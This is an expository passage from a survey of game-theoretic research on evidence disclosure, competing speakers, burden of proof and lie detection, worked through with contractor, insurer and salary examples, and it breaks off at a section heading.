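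They prove that the problem is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails. This means that a fast method for solving it, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems. Nobody has found a fast method for any of those problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The result holds even if there are only two outcomes and every type prefers the same one, and whether or not the judge may use chance in her decisions.

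With two outcomes and no use of chance, a rule is a list of reports that win approval, and a speaker wins if they can send any report on the list. The best list is hard to find because accepting a report may let in some types of speaker that the judge wants and others that she doesn't, and the value of adding one report depends on which others are already on the list. With 40 possible reports, there are about a trillion lists. Separating claims from evidence doesn't help if each claim requires one fixed piece of evidence. Speakers can make any claim, so the judge still has to choose which pieces of evidence should win approval.

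When the nested range condition holds, the judge can limit her search to honest rules, and Zhang and colleagues turn that search into a standard problem about cutting a network. With two outcomes, approval and refusal, the network has a point for each outcome and each type. Each type is linked to both outcomes, and each of these links has a weight equal to the judge's loss from misjudging that type. Further links, which cannot be cut, ensure that if she approves a type, she also approves every type that can pass for it. Among the sets of cuts that separate approval from refusal, the one with the lowest total weight gives the best honest rule, and well-known methods find it quickly.

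When the revelation principle fails, the method still finds the best honest rule, but a rule that isn't honest may be much better. For the polishing contractors, with the three types equally common, the best honest rule is for the owner to approve everyone.

The method requires all types to rank the outcomes the same way. If their rankings differ and the judge is not allowed to randomize, finding even the best honest rule is NP-hard with as few as three outcomes. Linear programming finds the best honest rule quickly when she can randomize.

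### When the judge gains nothing from commitment

In the polishing example, the best rule is also an equilibrium without commitment. The judge is not tempted to break it, unlike the house owner, who was tempted to break hers when a plausible contractor turned up without a certificate. Suppose the judge has promised nothing, types 2 and 3 show a 3, and type 1 shows whatever it can. On seeing a 3, she knows that the work deserves at least a 2 and wants to approve it. On seeing anything else, she concludes that the work deserves a 1 and wants to refuse it.

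Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 2006 that this holds generally when the judge either accepts or rejects and every speaker wants to be accepted. Even if the judge can't commit to a rule in advance, the game has an equilibrium that gives her as much as the best rule she could have announced. But it may also have equilibria that are worse for her, as the house owner's game did, and Glazer and Rubinstein's result gives no reason to expect the best one.

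In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) give conditions under which the good equilibrium is also the natural one. In an evidence game, a speaker holds evidence and may show all or some of it. The judge then chooses a reward, such as a salary. Every type of speaker wants the highest possible reward, while the judge wants to pay each type what it is worth. Whatever she believes about the speaker, she likes a reward less the further it is above or below her ideal. A speaker with more evidence can always pass for one with less, so the nested range condition holds.

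Their example is a professor negotiating a salary with a dean. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth $60,000 on average. A quarter have good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and are worth $90,000. The remaining quarter have bad evidence, such as a rejection, and are worth $30,000. Without commitment, those with good evidence show it and get $90,000. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the dean pays anyone who shows nothing the average for the two silent groups, in thousands of dollars:

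(0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = 50

The dean could not do better by promising to reward candour. To persuade professors to show a rejection, he would have to pay them at least as much as he pays those who show nothing, even though the professors with a rejection are worth less. Given that constraint, he comes closest to the true values of the two groups by paying both $50,000, which is what he would pay without any promise.

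The general proof uses the same idea. In the equilibria that Hart and colleagues consider, a type that hides evidence to pass for another is always worth less than the type it imitates. To separate the two, the judge would have to give the less valuable type a larger reward, and she would rather reward them equally.

These are the truth-leaning equilibria from the previous section, in which a speaker shows all its evidence whenever it loses nothing by doing so. Hart and colleagues derive them by adding to the game a tiny bonus for revealing the whole truth and a tiny chance that a speaker reveals it regardless, perhaps by attaching a document by mistake. They then let both shrink to zero.

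A second version of the salary example shows why even a tiny chance of full disclosure matters. Of the quarter of professors who have an accepted paper, one in five now also has a rejection. Those with only the acceptance are worth $102,000 and those with both are worth $42,000, so the group still averages $90,000. In one equilibrium, nobody shows anything and everyone gets $60,000. This requires the dean to believe that anyone who showed an acceptance would be at least 70% likely to be hiding a rejection, although only 20% of professors with an acceptance have one. In a truth-leaning equilibrium, he would assume that a professor who unexpectedly showed only an acceptance had no rejection, and pay $102,000, so professors with an acceptance would show it.

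Hart and colleagues prove that an evidence game has only one truth-leaning outcome, and that it is the same outcome the judge would get from the best rule she could commit to. In this version of the result, she can't set rewards by lottery, which could matter for some preferences.

The result also depends on every speaker wanting more. Suppose professors with a rejection would most like to earn $46,000, because higher pay brings duties they would rather avoid. If the dean can't commit to salaries in advance, showing the rejection gets them $30,000, while silence gets them between $50,000 and $60,000, depending on how many of them stay silent. Silence always gets them closer to $46,000, so they hide the rejection. If the dean can commit, he can promise $33,000 to anyone who shows a rejection and $60,000 to anyone who shows nothing. Professors with a rejection then prefer to show it, because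 $33,000 is closer to $46,000 than $60,000 is, and the dean pays everyone within $3,000 of their true value. The promise has to be binding because he would like to cut the salary to $30,000 once he has seen the rejection, and professors who expected him to do so would stay silent.

Hart and colleagues apply their result to the right to remain silent, which in the United States also bars courts from holding a defendant's silence against them. In the model, a court following the best rule it could commit to would draw the same inferences from silence as it does in the truth-leaning equilibrium, so they argue that courts should be allowed to draw them. That conclusion assumes that a defendant's silence depends only on the evidence they hold. The model does not cover defendants who stay silent because they distrust the police or want to protect a relative.

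Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, identify a class of problems with several speakers where the judge gains nothing by committing to a rule, even one that makes the speakers compete. They construct a simple disclosure game between the judge and each speaker separately, then use the equilibria of these games to build an equilibrium for the whole problem that gives her as much as the best rule with commitment. In these problems, she also gains nothing from making her decision partly at random, and loses nothing by choosing a rule whose incentives don't depend on what the speakers believe about each other.

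### Whether speakers would accept the judge's favourite equilibrium

Choosing the equilibrium that is best for the judge needs some justification, since the speakers may prefer another. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) tests equilibria from the speakers' side. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group of types could announce a joint change of strategy that would benefit all of them once the judge correctly understood who was taking part. To count, such a group must include every type that is both able and willing to join.

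The equilibrium in which no professor shows anything fails the test. Professors with an accepted paper could announce that they will all show it. The dean would work out that they are worth $90,000 on average and pay them that, so even those who are also hiding a rejection would gain. This argument doesn't rely on a bonus for telling the truth or on documents attached by mistake. Gieczewski and Titova prove that every truth-leaning outcome in an evidence game is also coalition-proof, so no group of speakers could overturn the judge's favourite outcome in these games.

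Outside evidence games, rewarding honest reports is not always the best rule. In one example, a centrist politician seeking re-election knows whether the country needs left-wing or right-wing policies, and the two are equally likely. He can prove which it needs or say nothing. The voter gets 1 from electing the challenger whose policies the country needs, 0 from electing the other challenger, and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. If he reveals the truth, he loses his job. If he says nothing and she stays uncertain, he keeps it.

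In the voter's favourite equilibrium, she always learns the truth. This requires her to treat silence as strong evidence for one side, for example that the country needs left-wing policies, so that the incumbent also loses his job if he stays silent. But he has the same reason to stay silent whichever policies the country needs. He could announce that he will always say nothing, and a voter who believed him would learn nothing from his silence and re-elect him. Only the equilibrium in which he stays silent is coalition-proof, and it gives her a payoff of 0.9.

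Commitment would then be valuable to the voter again. If she could commit to electing the left-wing challenger whenever the incumbent said nothing, the incumbent could not keep his job by staying silent. Her payoff would then be 1, provided he told the truth when he had nothing to lose by it.

The example is not an evidence game because the incumbent does better when the voter can't tell the two cases apart than he would in either case if she knew the truth. In an evidence game, speakers the judge can't tell apart get something between what the least and most valuable of them would get if she could identify them. Gieczewski and Titova show that a coalition-proof equilibrium always exists when payoffs have this property, but may not exist otherwise.

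## A rival who can always refute a false claim

The incumbent politician kept his job by staying silent because nobody else could show the voter which policies the country needed. If the challenger whose policies it needed had known this and been able to prove it, he would have told her. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when such competition gives a judge all the information she needs, even if she isn't sceptical enough to infer it from silence.

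### When both sides can prove the truth

The contractor has a grade from 1 to 5, and the client pays £1,000 for each point of quality she expects. A credulous client pays £3,000 to anyone who shows nothing, so a contractor with a 1 or a 2 hides the grade. If a second speaker can also show the grade and wants the client to pay as little as possible, that speaker shows a 1 or a 2, and the contractor shows a 4 or a 5. Nobody needs to show a 3, because £3,000 is then the right price. The client always pays the correct amount, even though she infers nothing from silence.

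The same reasoning applies to any decision on which the speakers' interests are directly opposed. If the judge is about to make the wrong decision, one side would do better under the right one, so that side will use its ability to prove the truth.

Milgrom and Roberts find that a sophisticated judge may not need competition if she knows enough about the question and the speakers' aims, because she can rely on unraveling. An unsophisticated or poorly informed judge needs help, but competition alone doesn't generally provide enough. For example, if two contractors worked on the same job and both want a high payment, both will hide a grade of 1.

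Opposed interests solve that problem. Milgrom and Roberts identify a second case, in which the judge tries to promote the speakers' welfare. If the right decision is the one that gives the speakers the largest total benefit, any decision with a smaller total leaves at least one speaker worse off than under the right decision, and that speaker has a reason to object.

### Believing a claim until someone refutes it

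So far, we have assumed that each side can prove the whole truth. Often a rival can show that a claim is wrong but not what is right.

Suppose a contractor has repaired storm damage and an arbitrator must decide how much the insurer owes. The damage was low, middle or high, and the right awards are £1,000, £2,000 and £3,000 respectively. Both sides know the true level. The contractor, who wants a high award, speaks first and claims that the damage was at one of these levels, but has no evidence. The insurer, who wants a low award, may then reply with one document. If the claim is false, the insurer has a document that rules it out but leaves both other levels open. If the claim is true, no such document exists.

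The arbitrator announces a simple rule. She'll believe the contractor unless the insurer refutes the claim, in which case she'll award £1,000. The awards are then:

| True damage | Contractor claims low | Contractor claims middle | Contractor claims high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | £1,000 | £1,000 (insurer refutes) | £1,000 (insurer refutes) |
| Middle | £1,000 | £2,000 | £1,000 (insurer refutes) |
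| High | £1,000 | £1,000 (insurer refutes) | £3,000 |

In the middle and high rows, the contractor does best by telling the truth. In the low row it gets £1,000 whatever it says. The award is therefore right in every case, although neither side can prove how bad the damage was. Some claims may still be false, because a contractor with low damage loses nothing by claiming more.

The arbitrator doesn't have to commit to this rule in advance. Only a contractor with low damage has nothing to lose by making a claim that the insurer will refute, so after a refutation the arbitrator can reasonably conclude that the damage was low.

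The insurer does need to hear the claim before choosing its document, like the surveyor in the first section.

Suppose the insurer can no longer refute a claim of high damage when the damage is middle. A contractor with middle damage then claims high damage and collects £3,000. If the arbitrator realises this, and middle and high damage are equally common, she might award £2,500 for any claim of high damage that the insurer does not refute. A contractor with middle damage still prefers £2,500 to £2,000, so it lies, and a contractor with high damage now receives £500 less than it is owed.

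No cleverer rule would help. Suppose a rule gave the contractor £3,000 when the damage was high. The contractor would then have a way of arguing that wins £3,000 whatever the insurer replies. It could argue the same way when the damage was middle and still win £3,000, because every document the insurer has in that case is one it would also have if the damage were high.

The missing proof could instead come from the contractor making the claim. If contractors with high damage had a document ruling out middle damage, the arbitrator could demand it from anyone who claimed high. She can tell two states apart only if a rival can refute the false claim or the speaker can support the true one.

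Some of the insurer's documents are unnecessary. There are six possible false claims, two for each level of damage, but the contractor has no reason to make the three that understate the damage. The awards would stay the same even if the insurer lost its evidence against those three.

### A judge who doesn't know what each side wants

The arbitrator's rule relies on her knowing that the contractor wants a high award. Suppose instead that the first speaker wants a low award and the second wants a high one. If the damage is high and the first speaker claims it is low, the arbitrator awards £1,000 whether or not the second speaker refutes the claim, so the first speaker benefits from lying.

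Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied a judge who may know very little about what the speakers want or how they choose their messages. The speakers are informed, send messages one after another, and have limited ability to prove their claims. Lipman and Seppi gave necessary and sufficient conditions for the existence of robust inference rules, which are ways of interpreting the messages that lead the judge to the full truth despite how little she knows about the speakers. Their earlier working paper had shown that full revelation was possible in equilibrium with very limited proof. A robust rule is more useful in practice, because the judge can follow it without knowing the speakers' strategies.

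They found that surprisingly little proof is needed when the listener knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict, because someone will always have a reason to correct a mistaken conclusion.

This can work with two speakers if the arbitrator changes her rule slightly. She believes the first speaker unless the second refutes the claim. If the second speaker refutes it, he must also say what the truth is, and she believes him.

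Let θ be the true state and d(θ) the right decision. If the first speaker reports θ, the second can't refute it, so the decision is d(θ). If the first speaker lies, the second can refute the lie and report θ, which also leads to d(θ). The second speaker will do something else only if he prefers the result to d(θ), and because their preferences are opposed, that result is worse for the first speaker. The first speaker therefore can't gain by lying.

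This holds whichever speaker wants a high award and however common each level of damage is. But the second speaker needs to be able to refute all six false claims, including the three that didn't matter before.

The rule works even though the second speaker may be willing to lie. Suppose the damage was middle and the first speaker, who wants a low award, claims it was low. The second speaker can disprove that, say the damage was high, and win £3,000. The first speaker can foresee this and does better by admitting that the damage was middle. The judge would believe the second speaker's lie, but the second speaker gets the chance to tell it only if the first speaker makes a mistake.

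### Allies and side payments

The two speakers' interests must be opposed on every mistake the judge might make. Suppose the second speaker is a supplier to whom the contractor owes £2,000. The supplier wants the award to be large enough to cover the debt. If the damage was low, both speakers would prefer an award of £2,000 to the correct £1,000. The contractor then claims the damage was middle, and the supplier withholds the document that would refute the claim. This can happen even if the judge has seen the two argue bitterly over other matters.

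A side payment can also lead opponents to collude. When the insurer pays the award from its own funds, no deal can leave both sides better off, because letting a contractor with low damage claim high would cost the insurer £2,000 and the contractor would gain only £2,000. But if the insurer sends an adjuster who earns a £200 bonus for each claim he refutes, the contractor can offer him £500 to withhold the document, and both of them gain at the insurer's expense. Collusion is therefore a greater danger when the person who argues the case doesn't bear the loss.

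### When the rival knows less

The insurer in the example knows exactly what the contractor knows, but rivals often have separate evidence or none. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models speakers who may each receive a noisy signal about the state. A speaker with a signal can show it or pretend to have none, as in Dye's model, but can't misreport it.

If showing and hiding evidence are both free, adding a second speaker has no effect on what the first one discloses. He reveals all signals above the same threshold he would use if he were alone. He wants his own message to make the judge's opinion as favourable as possible, because a better opinion before she hears the rival leads to a better one afterwards. The rival may give her useful evidence, but it can't show that the first speaker is hiding something.

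The arbitrator can still use the fact that one side is likely to know more. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an adversarial procedure, in which the two sides present their cases to the arbitrator, with an inquisitorial one, in which she investigates for herself. Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly better even when the arbitrator's own investigation would leave her as well informed, on average, as the two parties. The advantage comes from her freedom to decide which side bears the burden of proof.

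Suppose a contractor's work is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If it's sound, the contractor can prove it nine times in ten. If it's faulty, the owner can prove it only three times in ten. When neither side offers proof, the work is seven times as likely to be faulty as sound, because a contractor with sound work could usually have proved it, so the arbitrator should rule for the owner. She rules wrongly only when the work is sound and the contractor can't prove it, which is 5% of all cases.

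If she investigated for herself and found the truth six times in ten, which is the average of the two parties' rates, she would have to guess the other four times and would be wrong in 20% of cases.

In this simplified version, the adversarial procedure is better only because one party knows more than the other. If each could prove a true case six times in ten, the arbitrator would be wrong 20% of the time under either procedure. In the 1997 working-paper version, Shin reports that each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the last, but this is not true of the arbitrator's own information.

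The arbitrator must know which party is better informed. If she mistakenly put the burden of proof on the owner, ruling for the contractor whenever neither party offered proof, she would be wrong in 35% of cases.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, are less favourable to adversarial procedures. They model an adversarial court that bases its estimate on each side's most favourable piece of evidence and an idealised neutral investigator who averages a sample, and find that neither method is always better.

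Suppose there are 20 measurements of a wall's strength, each side shows the court the one that suits it best, and the court takes the midpoint of the two. Whether this is more accurate than averaging all 20 can depend on how the measurements are distributed. If they are spread evenly over a fixed range around the truth, the midpoint's typical error is about half that of the average. If they follow a bell curve, the midpoint's typical error is about 70% larger than the average's, because the most extreme measurements vary a lot from one batch to the next.

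### When refuting a claim costs money

Suppose the insurer doesn't know how bad the damage was and has to pay £400 for a survey to find out. To keep things simple, there is no middle level, and low and high damage are equally common. The arbitrator believes any claim that the insurer doesn't refute.

If every contractor told the truth, the insurer would have no reason to pay for surveys. But then contractors with low damage could claim high damage without being caught. The insurer saves £2,000 each time it catches a false claim, so it surveys claims of high damage only if at least a fifth of them are false. In equilibrium it surveys every such claim, and at least a quarter of contractors with low damage lie. All the awards are correct, but only because enough contractors lie to make surveys worthwhile.

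If a survey cost more than £1,000, the insurer would stop ordering them, and all the lies would succeed. A survey would save £1,000 on average even if every contractor with low damage lied, because only half of the claims of high damage would be false. These examples assume that a survey always reveals the truth. The next section considers cases where lies are not always exposed.

When releasing evidence costs money, adding a second speaker can also lead the first to reveal less. Suppose an owner pays a contractor £1,000 times the probability she assigns to its work being sound. She starts at 50%. A few contractors have a test report that would raise this to 70%, but releasing it costs £150. With no second speaker, a contractor that has the report releases it, because its payment rises from about £500 to £700.

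Now there is also a rival, who wants the payment to be low. Half the time, the rival knows whether the work is sound, and if it knows the work is faulty, it shows the owner proof. If the rival shows nothing, the owner's estimate of the chance that the work is sound rises from 50% to 67% if she hasn't seen the report, or from 70% to 82% if she has. The contractor has read the report, so it expects the rival to show nothing 85% of the time. It expects an average payment of about £567 if it withholds the report and £700 if it releases it. The difference is now only £133, which is less than the report costs, so the contractor withholds it.

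Kartik and colleagues prove a general version of this. A speaker who stays silent because disclosure is burdensome believes the judge underestimates him. He expects other people's evidence to move her closer to his view, so he leaves some of the persuasion to them. This happens even when the other speaker is an opponent, and the more informative the opponent is, the less the first speaker discloses.

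The judge gains the rival's evidence but loses some of the first speaker's, and she can end up worse off than with one speaker. With two speakers, even lowering the cost of disclosure can harm her. Kartik and colleagues say that this qualifies arguments such as Shin's, because preparing evidence for arbitration and litigation is expensive.

The effect reverses when hiding evidence, rather than disclosing it, costs money. In January 2015, for example, the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. A speaker who risks a fine hides evidence only if doing so will give the judge a better opinion of him than he deserves. He expects a second speaker to lower that opinion toward what he deserves, so he gains less by hiding evidence and discloses more. A judge in this position always benefits from hearing another speaker.

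### When both sides can lie at a price

A rival may be able to contradict a claim without being able to refute it. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, study speakers who can report anything but lose more the further they depart from the truth. The losses might come from damaged reputations, legal penalties or the effort of falsifying records. The truth is a number, and the judge wants to approve if it is above zero and refuse if it is below. One speaker leans towards approval and the other towards refusal. Both know the number exactly, and they report at the same time.

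With only the first speaker, there are many equilibria, and in each he reports truthfully when the number is very low or very high. He makes the same favourable report for every number in a range between these, including some below zero. The range shrinks as the judge demands a higher report before approving. When she demands the most, she always makes the right decision, and when she demands the least, she learns so little from the favourable report that she would do as well by tossing a coin.

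Sanesi and Vaccari focus on a two-speaker equilibrium in which both speakers tell the truth about extreme numbers and sometimes lie about those near zero. A very sceptical judge may do better with one speaker than in this equilibrium. To compare the two settings fairly, they apply the same test of reasonable beliefs to both, which leaves one outcome in each. Under this test, a second speaker always helps the judge if the two speakers mirror each other. If they don't, the second speaker helps when she loses enough by lying, because she still restrains the first speaker but causes few mistakes herself.

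A decision that is better for the judge can be worse for everyone as a group. Suppose a contractor spends £300 to hide a minor fault and gains £800 when the owner approves the work, while the owner loses £100. Together they are £400 better off than if the owner had refused. A rival whose presence prevented the deception would improve the owner's decision but reduce the total. If approval also cost the rival £700, preventing the deception would improve both the decision and the total. Sanesi and Vaccari find both patterns in their model, depending on how much each speaker cares about the outcome and how expensive lying is.

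### Competing speakers in the laboratory

In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) ran a game of this kind with 192 students over 30 rounds. In each round, a computer drew a whole number between −100 and 100, usually not far from zero, and showed it to two speakers. A judge had to guess whether the number was positive or negative, and earned 600 points for a correct guess and 200 for a wrong one. One speaker earned 800 extra points if the judge guessed positive, and the other earned 800 extra if the judge guessed negative. The speakers could report any number in the range, but lost 8⅓ points for each unit their report differed from the truth. In one version both speakers reported, and in the other the second speaker only watched. The groups of three changed every round.

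A lie of more than 96 units costs more than the 800 points it could earn. A judge who hears only the speaker who wants "positive" could therefore insist on a report of at least 96 and never be wrong. Speakers with small positive numbers would have to exaggerate to convince her; one who saw a 20, for example, would spend 633 points to report a 96. In another equilibrium, she accepts any report of 48 or more and does little better than chance.

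| | One speaker | Two opposed speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses in the most informative equilibrium | 100% | 100% |
| Correct guesses in a less informative equilibrium | 53% | 62% |
| Correct guesses by the students | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Average cost of misreporting, per group and round | 86 points | 182 points |

Adding a second speaker did not significantly change the judges' earnings. Each speaker spent about as much on lying as a speaker who reported alone, so the total roughly doubled, and both speakers were worse off. The share of reports that were truthful fell from 56.5% to 49.2%.

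Judges were right 95% of the time when the two reports pointed the same way, but only 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss, when they conflicted. Judges could tell from a conflict that at least one speaker was lying, but neither speaker could prove which. This game shows how much the document matters in the repair example, where the insurer could use it to prove who was lying.

Experiments with hard evidence have been more encouraging. Albertazzi and colleagues cite one in which speakers could hide the truth but not misstate it. Competition led to significantly more disclosure and raised judges' earnings, though some speakers still hid evidence. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, also found that competing sellers disclosed more. The sellers often reported selectively, and buyers lowered their bids in response, but not by enough.

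Results from cheap-talk experiments are mixed. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, adding a second expert did not lead to better-informed decisions in two experiments where the state was a single number. In another, two speakers who each privately knew their own preferences came close to revealing everything. *Communication With Multiple Senders and Multiple Dimensions* describes an experiment in which the state had several parts and competing speakers gave judges nearly enough information to work out the whole truth. Judges used this information well when the speakers' known biases made one of them trustworthy from the start. Otherwise, judges had to combine what they heard about different parts of the state, but they tended to treat each part as a separate question.

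In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) had competing experts testify to participants acting as jurors. Contrary to game theory's predictions, the experts told the truth often enough for the jurors to make better decisions. However, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) reports a second set of experiments in which competing testimony alone did not bring unsophisticated jurors up to the level of sophisticated ones.

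## A rival who exposes lies only some of the time

The insurer in the last section could disprove every false claim that mattered, and its surveys always revealed the truth. Real checks miss some lies. A surveyor may open up the wrong wall, and a barrister may never think of the question that would expose a witness's lie. A speaker may decide to risk lying if a rival would catch the lie only some of the time.

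### How much risk stops a lie

A contractor tells an owner that its work is sound, and she must approve or refuse it. Work of this kind is sound three times in ten. She approves if the work is at least as likely to be sound as faulty, so with no other information she would refuse. Approval is worth 1 to the contractor. A rival wants her to refuse. If the contractor lies, the rival exposes the lie with probability d, and the contractor then loses the approval and pays a penalty L. For now, the rival can't discredit a true claim.

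Take the equilibrium in which every contractor with sound work says so. A contractor with faulty work can admit it and get nothing, or it can lie. If the owner approves unexposed claims with probability a, a lie earns on average

(1 − d)a − dL

If she approves all of them, a is 1 and this is negative whenever d is above 1/(1 + L). Nobody lies above that threshold, so she is right to approve. The threshold is one half if the penalty equals the value of approval, and one quarter if the penalty is three times that value.

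Below the threshold some contractors must lie. If none did, the owner would approve every claim, and lying would pay. But if too many did, she would refuse every claim, and lying would bring only the risk of a penalty. The equilibrium sits where she is undecided about an unexposed claim. True claims make up 0.3 of all cases. If a share x of contractors with faulty work lie, unexposed lies make up 0.7x(1 − d). The two are equal when

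x = (3/7)/(1 − d)

The contractors must be indifferent too, which requires a = dL/(1 − d). No player has to choose at random. Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, recalls Harsanyi's standard reading of such equilibria, in which each player has slightly different tastes and a firm preference, and only looks random to the others.

With L = 1, the results are:

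| | d = 0.25 | d = 0.4 | d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors with faulty work who lie | 57% | 71% | 0% |
| Unexposed claims the owner approves | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Sound work refused, as a share of all cases | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Faulty work approved, as a share of all cases | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Total error | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Lies exposed, as a share of all cases | 10% | 20% | 0% |

When d rises from 0.25 to 0.4, lies become more common and the owner still errs in 30% of cases, the same rate as if she refused everyone. The number of lies caught doubles, so a rival that reported its catches would seem to be doing better. At 0.6 nobody lies, so the rival catches no one and every decision is right.

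The contractors gain at first. Those with sound work get approval twice as often at 0.4 as at 0.25, while those with faulty work earn nothing on average either way. In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) also find that an accurate detector sometimes benefits deceivers, although the speaker in their model wants the judge to guess wrong whatever the truth is.

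These formulas don't apply when d exceeds 4/7, because they would make the share x greater than 1. If the penalty L is below 3/4, every contractor with faulty work lies when d is between 4/7 and 1/(1 + L), and the owner still approves unexposed claims because the rival has exposed enough of the lies. Her error rate is then 0.7(1 − d). With a penalty of 0.25, for example, lying stops only when d reaches 0.8, and at d = 0.7 she errs in 21% of cases.

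### Why an unexposed claim gains credibility

The rise from 57% to 71% occurs because the owner knows that the rival has looked for a lie, so she trusts a claim more when the rival finds nothing. If contractors kept lying at the old rate, she would approve every unexposed claim, and more contractors would then want to lie.

A penalty alone doesn't have this effect. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) studies speakers who face a penalty for lying, with larger penalties for bigger lies, whether or not anyone catches them. Suppose our contractor faced a fixed penalty for any lie and the owner never found out. The share of contractors with faulty work who lie would then stay at 3/7 until the penalty exceeded the value of approval, and drop to zero after that, so raising the penalty would never make lies more frequent.

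The example also treats every lie as equally easy to catch, but speakers can choose lies that are harder to catch. *The Way People Lie in Markets* reports a market experiment with repeated dealings in which people who cared about their reputations switched from lies that others could detect later to lies they could deny. Better detection of one kind of lie may therefore do little to reduce the total number of lies.

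Deterrence also changes who lies. Konrad, Lohse and Qari, in *Deception Detection and the Role of Self-Selection*, filmed people who could misreport in a tax experiment at the risk of an audit and a fine. Students who watched the films did significantly worse than chance at spotting the liars, and worse still when the threat of an audit had deterred more people from lying. The researchers attribute this to only good liars having taken the risk. An owner who measured d on ordinary contractors could therefore overestimate how many of the remaining liars her rival surveyor will catch.

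### Debaters who are given a side and debaters who choose one

With no penalty, the threshold is 1, so only certain exposure deters lying. A debater faces no penalty if a judge has assigned it to the false side and it gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing. It gets 0 whether it concedes or its rival catches it lying, so it loses nothing by lying.

The rival can help the owner decide correctly without making contractors honest. If d is 0.9, every contractor with faulty work lies, but the owner errs in only 7% of cases. When d is below 4/7, so many claims are false that she refuses them all and errs in 30% of cases.

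Suppose a debater can choose which side to argue, and the judge accepts that side unless the rival exposes the claim as false. If the rival exposes a false claim with probability d, the debater is certain to win with the true side but wins with probability 1 − d with the false one. Any chance of exposure therefore makes the true side the better choice.

Both cases follow from one condition. If honesty earns v, lying doesn't pay when

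d > (1 − v)/(1 + L)

A debater assigned to the false side has v = 0, and one free to pick the winning side has v = 1. A judge could also give partial credit for conceding. If a concession earned half as much as a win, the threshold with no penalty would fall from 1 to 1/2.

Free choice works this well only if the truth tends to win when the rival exposes nothing. Suppose the false answer sounds better, and the judge picks it nine times in ten unless the lie is exposed, which happens with probability d. A debater that defends the false answer wins with probability 0.9(1 − d). If it defends the truth, its rival defends the false answer, so the debater wins with probability d + 0.1(1 − d). The truth is the better choice only if d is above 4/9, and below that a debater that wants to win will defend the false answer.

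An advantage of assigning sides is that someone always argues against the false answer. If debaters can choose their sides, both may pick the same one, and choosing the false answer is risky only if the other debater would oppose it. A designer who wants honest debaters may therefore prefer different rules from one who wants every claim tested. A later section describes experiments on whether AI debaters respond to such incentives.

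### When the speaker can commit to how often it lies

So far the contractor has decided what to say after learning whether its work is sound. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, study a speaker that commits to a reporting policy before it learns the truth. A contractor might do this by hiring a laboratory whose rate of false passes the owner knows. Their main model has no penalty for lying, and the judge sees both the message and whether it has been exposed as a lie.

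With our numbers, their speaker lies in the bad state with probability (3/7)/(1 − d), as before, until d reaches 4/7. The owner is undecided about an unexposed claim, but now she approves it, under the policy that suits the contractor best. For any d in this range, she approves 60% of all cases, half of them wrongly. Her total error is again 30%, but she never refuses sound work.

This arrangement works only if the contractor can commit in advance to how often it will lie. Otherwise, once the owner approved every unexposed claim, the contractor would lie whenever its work was faulty, and she would stop approving them. A contractor that can commit promises to lie only as often as she will tolerate. If the rival exposes lies more often, she will tolerate more lying, and the contractor will lie up to the new limit.

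When d is above 4/7, the committed speaker sometimes lies in the good state as well. If d is 0.8, a contractor with sound work says that it is faulty 56% of the time, and one with faulty work says that it is sound 95% of the time. The owner approves unless she learns that a claim of sound work was a lie. She approves even when the contractor says "faulty", because that message often comes from contractors with sound work. A contractor with faulty work can therefore occasionally tell the truth without risk. Her error is about 17%, compared with 14% if contractors could not commit and always claimed to have sound work.

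Even that improvement disappears if speakers can be vague. The statement "the work is either sound or faulty" is never a lie. Suppose the contractor commits to saying this whenever the work is sound and three times in seven when it is faulty, and to admitting the fault otherwise. The owner approves after the vague statement and still errs in 30% of cases, and the rival has no lie to expose. Min and Ederer also prove that with three or more states, a committed speaker can completely escape the effects of lie detection, even without vague messages.

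The owner would do better with a check that sometimes revealed the truth whatever the contractor had said. The check would then be equally likely to find nothing whether or not the contractor had lied, so finding nothing would not make the contractor more credible. At d = 0.4, her error would fall from 30% to 18%, because she would make her usual mistakes only in the 60% of cases where the check found nothing.

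When the contractor's commitment is unreliable, better exposure of lies can make the owner's decisions worse. Suppose the contractor's promise binds it only 35% of the time, and the owner can't tell when. Contractors with faulty work will claim it is sound whenever the promise doesn't bind them, so at least 65% of them will lie. At d = 0.25, the owner will tolerate lies from only 57% of them, so she won't approve unexposed claims of sound work. In the equilibrium that is best for the speaker, contractors with sound work then say it is faulty, hoping the rival will expose them. The rival exposes a quarter of them, and the owner's error falls to 22.5%. At d = 0.4, she will tolerate lies from 71% of contractors with faulty work, so she approves unexposed claims of sound work again and her error goes back up to 30%.

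When there is no penalty, a speaker can use the same trick of lying in order to be caught even without commitment. The worked example therefore had to specify that contractors with sound work say so. Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas studied a speaker without commitment in a 2018 paper, *Communication with Detectable Deceit*. According to Min and Ederer, Dziuda and Salas found that better detection reduces lying, but to narrow many equilibria down to one, they needed extra assumptions about how the judge interprets unexpected messages.

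### When the judge and the speaker partly agree

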